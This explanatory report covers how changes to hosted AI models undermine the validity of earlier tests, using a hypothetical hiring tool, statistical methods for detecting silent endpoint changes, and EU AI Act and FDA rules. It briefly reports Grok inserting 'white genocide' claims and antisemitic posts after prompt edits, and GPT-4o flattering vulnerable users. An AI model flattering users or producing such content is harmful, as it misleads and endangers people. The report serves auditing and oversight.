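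Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Roughly seven weeks passed between the earliest change and the public explanation (LeadDev, *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*, 2026). One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling anyone. The complaint applies to any assessed product, since a test result is evidence only about the configuration tested.

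A customer had already found signs of a decline by analysing its own logs. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, and benvanik (2026) posted a version on GitHub as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Code read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often.

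Much of the decline came in mid-February, before any of the three changes Anthropic later named. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to a default introduced with the model Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which lets the model set how long it thinks. He also corrected part of the analysis, which had linked the decline to the disappearance of the model's reasoning from the logs. He said Anthropic had only stopped displaying the reasoning and the model still produced it.

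The logs are good evidence that the tool behaved differently for this customer, but only weak evidence of why. The customer was also starting new projects and going from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more. Claude itself wrote the analysis. The early period contains only about 1,200 edits, and the later one nearly 15,000. The logs also end too early to show much about the 26 March bug, or anything about the April instruction.

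Changing a product's instructions can alter its behaviour far more drastically. On 14 May 2025 somebody at xAI altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the change was unauthorised and bypassed the normal review. The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

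Less than two months later, an update restored discarded instructions for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI's engineers tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to lines telling Grok not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the history of the published prompts, so anyone relying on that history to know Grok's instructions would have been misled.

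### Drift while the model stays the same

Test results can become less valid over time even when a system's weights, servers and instructions stay fixed, because its inputs, surroundings or behaviour can change. Researchers call this kind of change drift. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record patients' outcomes, which researchers can compare with a model's predictions.

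In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients in US veterans' hospitals would develop this injury during their stay. They trained the models on admissions from 2003, left them unchanged and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models remained about as good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. But the regression models increasingly overestimated the risk, a trend closely linked to changes in how often the injury occurred. The overestimates from the random forest and neural network models stayed small and stable.

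A hiring tool that drifted in this way could still rank applicants sensibly, but a fixed cut-off would cause harm. If scores rose over the years, a minimum score of 60 would let through many more people than the employer had planned, and if they fell, it would shut out applicants who would previously have got interviews.

A move to a new site can have a similar effect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of a sepsis warning model that Epic Systems, a health software company, supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where 50 per cent is chance. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent, but the test found 63 per cent across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two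 thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform much better.

A second study by Wong and colleagues found that the same model's daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent across 24 hospitals when the pandemic began in early 2020, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Some of those alerts were probably right, since severe Covid-19 can lead to sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because too many were spurious.

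### New uses and retired models

People also start using a system in ways its provider did not test. In its review of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus of its safety work. The new use made the updated model more dangerous, because a flattering answer could do much more harm to someone thinking of stopping their medication than to someone planning a holiday.

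Sometimes a customer cannot keep the version it assessed. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down text-davinci-003 and several other older models on 4 January 2024, which gave customers six months to choose a replacement, adapt their prompts and test again. That March, it had given users of Codex, its model for writing code, only a few days' notice of a shutdown. After researchers protested that they could no longer reproduce published work, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a research programme.

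### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Of these changes, only a substantial modification obliges the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the EU conformity assessment. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The intended purpose includes what the provider writes in its instructions, technical file and sales material, so a provider can widen it by wording a brochure carelessly.

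The threshold for when a change affects compliance is vague. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, which could cover much ordinary maintenance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, turns to the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules for guidance. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The Blue Guide also lets a manufacturer reuse old tests for anything the change did not affect, which should make a new assessment cheaper than the original.

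The exemption for planned changes has two sources. The definition excludes whatever the provider foresaw or planned. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance. A hiring tool built on a hosted model does not normally learn from the recruiter's decisions, so the software firm would rely on the general definition. A statement such as "we may update the model from time to time" would probably be too vague to count as a plan, though the Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

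Schnurr wants the Commission to give clearer criteria and examples, and to exempt routine updates from the rule so that firms do not delay improvements. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient reading, are among the companies that supported the series in which his paper appeared. Still, his argument has merit, because the rule should not give a firm that finds a bias in its tool a reason to leave it there.

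Under a lenient rule, many small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but concedes that these would add to the burden on providers. The recent failures support some check of this kind. OpenAI combined changes that had each looked harmless, and Anthropic's word limit caused damage in combination with other edits to the prompt.

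### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

American medical device law has a more developed version of the planned change. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) express power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how a manufacturer may later alter a device without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

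- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks

The manufacturer of a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another make of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 92 per cent of bleeds. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the new version meets that threshold and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, it can release the update and record the evidence in its own files. The plan does not cover a version that finds only 90 per cent. The device must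 also keep its intended use, and the manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review to change the plan.

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and the agency had authorised most of them without such a plan.

The important difference from the hiring tool is that the FDA approves the plan and can reject a pass mark that is too low. The software firm assesses its own tool, so it would write its plan, choose its pass marks and decide whether they were strict enough.

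### Four changes to the hiring tool

Suppose the firm's technical file describes a tool for ranking applicants for warehouse and shop jobs. The firm has tested it on 500 CVs and recorded the error rates by sex and by age group. Under the EU rule, four changes might turn out as follows.

**A new model version.** The firm switches to the model company's latest release. Overall accuracy improves, but the tool now gives lower scores than before to suitable applicants over 50. Schnurr discusses a similar case and concludes that whether the change is a substantial modification depends on what the original assessment anticipated. If the file has no plan for replacing the model, it probably is one, because the change affects accuracy for a group that the firm had to consider. If the file has a plan that allows, for example, a replacement that raises no group's error rate by more than two percentage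 points, a version within that limit would have a good claim to the exemption, but one outside it would not.

**A prompt edit.** The firm tells the model to keep its explanations under 40 words. Such an edit is usually routine maintenance, but the firm can't be sure without testing, since Anthropic's word limit also looked harmless and lowered a coding score. If the 500 CVs receive much the same scores as before and recruiters still understand the explanations, the firm can record the result and carry on. If the shorter explanations omit the reasons recruiters need to question a score, the edit affects the requirement for human oversight and may be substantial.

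**A new job category.** The employer starts using the tool to rank nurses. Nobody has changed the software, so whether this calls for a new assessment depends on the purpose the firm specified. The file covers only warehouse and shop jobs, so nursing falls outside the assessed purpose, and the employer may take on a provider's duties by extending it. However, both uses belong to the same legal category, recruitment, and Schnurr regards expansion within one category as ambiguous. If the firm had described the tool as suitable for all jobs, the employer's decision would have made no legal difference, even if nobody had tested the tool on nurses. A broad description therefore lets the firm avoid later assessments, but it should also require the firm to produce much broader evidence at the start.

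**An unannounced change by the host.** To save money, the cloud host starts running the same model at lower numerical precision, and a larger number of suitable applicants now fall below the employer's cut-off. This seems to meet the definition of a substantial modification, because the firm did not plan the change and it affects accuracy. The definition has no exception for changes the provider did not make or know about. The firm might argue that the host altered its own service and not the hiring system, but the applicants' scores would be just as wrong. In practice nobody would start a new assessment, because only the host knows about the change, and it has never seen the firm's test results.

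### Upstream changes that the provider does not know about

The Act does little to close this gap. Schnurr finds that it barely addresses how companies in a supply chain should tell one another about modifications. The Act requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the firm needs to comply, but it does not specify that this must include advance notice of a new server setting. A general duty to report every change would not solve the problem either, because a large model company alters its systems constantly and the software firm would have to pick out the few changes that matter from many technical notices.

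The supplier often cannot tell which changes matter. Although it had full access to its own servers, Anthropic at first failed to connect a surge of complaints to a change it had made the same day. It would have been even less able to predict how that change would affect someone else's ranking of warehouse workers.

Even a planned and approved change to one AI system can cause problems in another that uses its output, as Schnurr shows with a hypothetical hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The vendor of the risk system retrains it on newer data, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, but the alarm system still uses them as before. The alarm system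 may therefore miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has altered it and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

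## How a customer can detect that a hosted model has changed

A software firm can check whether a rented model has changed by sending the same requests again and comparing the new answers with the old ones. For the hiring tool, the natural baseline is a batch of raw answers saved on the day the firm ran the tests in its technical file. The firm can then check later whether the endpoint still behaves like the one it assessed. It has to save these answers before the model changes, because it can't collect them afterward.

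Comparing the two batches is a hypothesis test. A model's possible answers to a prompt follow a probability distribution, and the null hypothesis is that this distribution is the same now as on the reference date. Because the firm sees only a sample of answers, it may conclude that an unchanged endpoint has changed (a false alarm) or miss a real change. The firm decides what rate of false alarms it can tolerate, often 5 or 1 per cent of tests on an unchanged endpoint, and then wants a test with high power, meaning one that catches a large share of real changes.

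A firm that tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms even if the endpoint never changed. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or must combine evidence from many tests before raising an alarm.

### Why identical requests get different answers

If a model had exactly one answer to every prompt, a single different word would prove a change. Hosted models vary, partly by design. At each step the model gives every token a raw score, *z*, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

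probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ (sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, the software should always pick that token.

Answers to identical requests still vary at temperature zero. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the chip may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B 1,000 identical requests at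 temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which began to diverge at around the 103rd token. Hosts may also send successive requests to different kinds of chip.

### Repeated benchmarks and comparisons of text

The most obvious way to look for a change is to repeat a benchmark and see whether the score moves. This needs only ordinary text answers, and the result is easy to interpret, but it is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark can also miss a change, since a model may get the same number of questions right while writing quite different answers.

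A customer can also check whether the model's writing style has changed, regardless of whether its answers are right. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They compared each feature in two batches using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely two sets of numbers are to differ this much if they come from the same distribution. Simple features were enough to tell models apart. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so a cautious tester divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features and an overall threshold of 5 per cent, the threshold for each feature would be 0.25 per cent.

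Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. Their preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. They then calculate:

distance = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, answers from different batches resemble each other as much as answers from the same batch, so the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester repeats the calculation on pairs of batches from the reference model. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as lower numerical precision and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical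 pattern to the text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They ran those weights themselves to get reference answers, and they treated both 16-bit and full precision as legitimate. Eleven endpoints still failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter the answers. Each audit cost less than $1.

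An honest host can fail a test because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, default system prompts, repetition penalties and other undocumented settings also alter answers. A dishonest host may send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which an average over all answers can hide. *API-TAIL* separates the two cases by looking at individual answers. Honest settings tend to shift the whole batch, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce.

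Customers who can run an authentic copy of a model can check whether an endpoint matches it, using the test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues propose in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026). As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, the tester takes one answer to each prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread roughly evenly over many prompts. A customer of a closed model has no such copy and must compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a later change but not whether the host was serving the advertised model at the start.

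### Tracking log-probabilities

Some hosts return token probabilities, usually as logarithms. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token, so the test can be very small. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates, depending on the host.

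The log-probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request, for example ten times at the reference date and ten times later, and averages the results for each token. The test statistic, *S*, is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

*S* = (|*a₁* − *b₁*| + |*a₂* − *b₂*| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) ÷ *n*

Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 at the reference date, and now have −0.52, −1.15 and −3.35. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.35, so *S*, their mean, is 0.14.

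A permutation test shows whether 0.14 is unusually large for this endpoint. The tester pools all 20 answers, divides them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the endpoint has not changed, the real division into old and new answers should not give an unusually large *S* compared with the random divisions. If only 4 of the 1,000 random divisions give an *S* of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and a tester with a 1 per cent limit concludes that the endpoint has changed.

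Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning the models by varying amounts, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise. The test could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model, was hard to detect with any of the methods they compared.

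### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice.

The temperature formula explains why near-ties are so sensitive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split between them moves from 50–50 to about 51–49, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to more than 99–1. If one token had already led by two points, the model would have picked it practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the change. The mathematical analysis confirms that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of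 signal to noise grows without limit for almost any small change if tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if one token leads.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and variation between batches make them common. To find them, the tester sends many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints, and sampled each one 50 times as a reference.

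Suppose an unchanged endpoint answers one such prompt with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and the reference sample contains both. The firm sends the prompt *n* more times and raises an alarm if all the answers are the same. The chance that all *n* answers are "yes" is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all are "no" is the same, so the probability of a false alarm is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 0.25 for three samples and about 0.002 for ten.

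If the model has changed so that it always answers "yes", the firm will get an alarm with three samples or with ten, so the extra samples only reduce false alarms. A partial change is harder to catch. If the split has moved to 80–20, the rule will miss the change in 48 per cent of three-answer samples and 89 per cent of ten-answer samples, because both words will still appear. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare how often each token appears. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. It is 0.5 when a prompt that used to split 50–50 between two tokens now always returns one of them, and 1 when the new answers share no tokens with the old ones.

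Using several prompts makes changes easier to detect and false alarms rarer. A change may raise both tied scores equally and leave one prompt's tie intact, but it is unlikely to do so for every prompt. Suppose the firm samples each of five prompts three times and raises an alarm only if at least four prompts return the same token in all three samples. If the prompts' results are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls from 0.25 with one prompt to about 0.016. In tests, five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with 50. Chauvin and colleagues settled on five prompts with three samples each, averaging the distance across prompts.

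| Method | What the host must return | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border-input tracking | Text | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The detection score is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between the rows mean little. In its comparison, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

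Chauvin and colleagues designed the two cheap methods and the benchmark, which contains many tiny changes. Gao and colleagues designed their test for larger changes, which partly explains its low score. Even so, the cheap methods cost so much less that a small software firm could afford to run either one all year.

### What monitoring has found on commercial endpoints

In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of almost three, so many smaller changes probably went unflagged.

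They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in about 11 endpoint-years of observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 31, roughly four times the rate.

When the team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of them confirmed or denied a particular change, so most of the 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed.

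Chauvin and colleagues used the border-input method to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the host Together AI confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the host had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Changes to a DeepSeek model at two other hosts may have had a similar cause. Hourly checks on these cheaper endpoints would cost an average of $0.52 a year each.

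Together AI lists such redirects in its documentation. If it classes a replacement as an upgrade, it automatically sends requests for the old model to the replacement. It classes a model as new if, for example, the style of its answers is materially different or its price is more than 10 per cent higher. In that case, it gives two weeks' notice and the customer has to make the switch. The host mittwald also redirected requests for two retired models in January, according to a post by martin-helmich on the software site Drupal.org. A software firm that didn't read these notices could be using a different model under the old name to rank applicants.

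A third project, Stability Monitor, sends each endpoint a fixed set of prompts, typically every few hours. Each "fingerprint" of the endpoint's behaviour requires 800 very short requests. To reduce repeated false alarms, the monitor combines the results of successive comparisons into a running measure of evidence and declares a change only when this measure crosses a fixed threshold (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). In controlled trials it detected a new model, new serving software and lower precision at the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

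Leshin and colleagues also compared hosts of the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable, while almost every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, the monitor detected a measurable change in the answers from another host, Parasail, although nobody had replaced the model. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

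Deliberate substitution may be more common among unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models in countries where the makers do not sell it. *影子API模型欺诈研究*, the Chinese version of a 2026 study of these "shadow APIs", reports that 45.83 per cent of fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model's identity.

### What an alarm leaves open

After an alarm, the software firm knows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not whether the change matters to an applicant. At the host Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues saw the returned tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the difference between two endpoints' answers correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. The firm has to rerun its own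 tests on CVs to learn whether the hiring scores have become worse.

A customer also can't tell from the alarm who made the change, because altered weights from the model company and new chips at the host can produce the same shift. Parasail's customers could know the cause only because the host explained it.

The test prompts go directly to the endpoint, so they do not test the product built on top of it. If the software firm rewrites its instructions to the model, or the employer adds a criterion, the endpoint will still pass every test even though the applicants' scores change. The recruiter and the employer normally have no access to the endpoint, so they depend on the software firm to monitor it.

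The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model has not changed. A method that checks only the first token can miss a change that makes long answers shorter. A fault that affects less than 1 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, would rarely alter enough of 15 hourly test requests to raise an alarm. A provider could also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones.

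### What providers could offer instead

Customers would have less need to test for changes if providers told them which model was running. The simplest way to do this is to offer a pinned version, a model name that the provider promises not to reuse for anything else. Mistral AI's *Changelog* lists dated names such as mistral-large-2512, so a customer can request that release instead of the newest one. OpenAI also sells dated versions, and Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in any of its 19 endpoints.

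Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but providers usually promise little about the servers that run it. Kimi-K2-0905 has a date in its name, yet it behaved differently from one host to another. A useful promise would therefore also cover numerical precision and serving software.

Hosts can provide change notices with little effort beyond writing them. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the numerical format and price of a model added in November. A software firm that received such details for every change could decide which changes called for new tests. However, customers must rely on the host to report changes accurately, and the notices can't include faults the host hasn't found.

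Hosts could also remove the accidental variation between identical requests. If the serving software always does its calculations in the same order, whatever the batch size, identical requests at temperature zero get identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab tried this with Qwen3-235B, and all 1,000 answers matched. A customer could then treat any difference between answers as a sign that the model had changed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that fixing the order slows the software by an average of 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's original version.

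A host can provide stronger assurance through hardware attestation, in which the chips running the model sign a statement of what software they have loaded. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. The method also limits the host to certain GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A cryptographic proof avoids that dependence. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model could have produced that answer, and the customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. But producing the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a proof took 388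 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. According to Song, the most efficient full-proof system still needs 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

Song reduces the work by proving only a random selection of the calculations. At the default settings, a host could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass, but secretly using a smaller model would make nearly all of it wrong, and the check would almost certainly catch that. Lowering the tolerance from one half to one tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even with a lighter setting than the default, a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

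Schemes that require much less computation prove less. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the host commits to the model's intermediate results so that a customer can check them. This adds under 1 per cent to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

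## How law and contract divide the duties

A software firm that notices a change in a model it rents still has to know who must act on it. In the EU, the AI Act assigns duties to each organisation according to what it does with the system. Contracts then shift much of the financial risk, usually towards the party with less bargaining power.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
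|---|---|---|
| Model company, as provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the training and testing, inform firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Model company, if the model poses systemic risk (Article 55) | Also evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
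| Software firm, as provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Meet the technical requirements, run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment, register the tool, correct it if it falls short | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer, as deployer (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, check its own input data, monitor the tool, keep logs, inform workers and applicants | 2 December 2027 |
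| Public bodies and some other deployers (Article 27) | Also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |

The software firm has the most duties, and most of them feed into the conformity assessment. Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the firm to put its name and contact details on the tool or in the accompanying documents.

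Article 26 requires the employer to use the tool as the firm's instructions describe and to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the employer controls the input, for example by adding its own criteria, it must ensure that the input is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it also uses the tool for promotions, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

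*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these are duties of care. The employer must monitor the tool but does not have to guarantee that it will harm nobody. The duty to suspend is stricter. An employer with reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using the tool, and tell the software firm and the authority without undue delay.

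Bias testing falls mainly to the provider. The July 2026 amendment also lets deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to look for bias, but this provision does not require them to do so (EUR-Lex). An employer that adds its own criterion may therefore check how that criterion affects disabled applicants.

A private employer filling warehouse jobs does not need a fundamental rights assessment either. A public hospital that uses the same tool to rank nurses does, because *Article 27* covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The hospital would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, and then send the results to the authority. *Fundamental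 Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that this is a minimum and that national authorities may demand more of deployers, whereas the provider's duties are the same across the EU.

Article 55 applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers can follow the code of practice, which also covers responsibility within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's Commitment 8 divides the handling of systemic risk into four jobs: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give the people who hold these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code helps the employer very little, because it concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks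 and loss of control, and a company could fulfil Commitment 8 without checking how its model screens a nurse's CV.

### When the duties begin

Commentaries date the July amendment differently because it went through several steps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) records a Parliament position of 16 June and a Council decision of 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and the amendment did not change them.

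A hiring tool that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers both the software firm and the employer. A firm that launched its tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

The firm would struggle to keep this exemption. The company that supplies its model will eventually retire it, and moving to another could well count as a significant change, though the Act does not define the term. Until then, the exemption gives the firm a reason to put off improvements. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

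### How an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This could happen in the hiring case.

| What the employer does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Puts its own brand on the hiring tool | It becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
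| Fine-tunes the tool's model on its own past hiring decisions | It becomes the provider if this is a substantial modification, which is likely unless the firm planned for it |
| Ranks nurses with a tool assessed for warehouse jobs | It becomes the provider only if the new use counts as a substantial modification |
| Ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot | It becomes the provider, because the chatbot now has a high-risk purpose |

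The rule on new purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so it does not decide the nursing case, which depends instead on the definition of a substantial modification. In June 2026, according to Schnurr, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on that definition and on duties along the chain.

The chatbot mistake is the one an employer could most easily make without noticing. Recruiters at an employer with no hiring tool might start pasting CVs into a chatbot and asking for a ranking. If the employer adopts this as its way of selecting people, it needs a technical file, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, even though it has written no software and can't look inside the system.

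The original provider has to help. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, Article 25 specifies that this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendment also made refusal punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and mid-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000.

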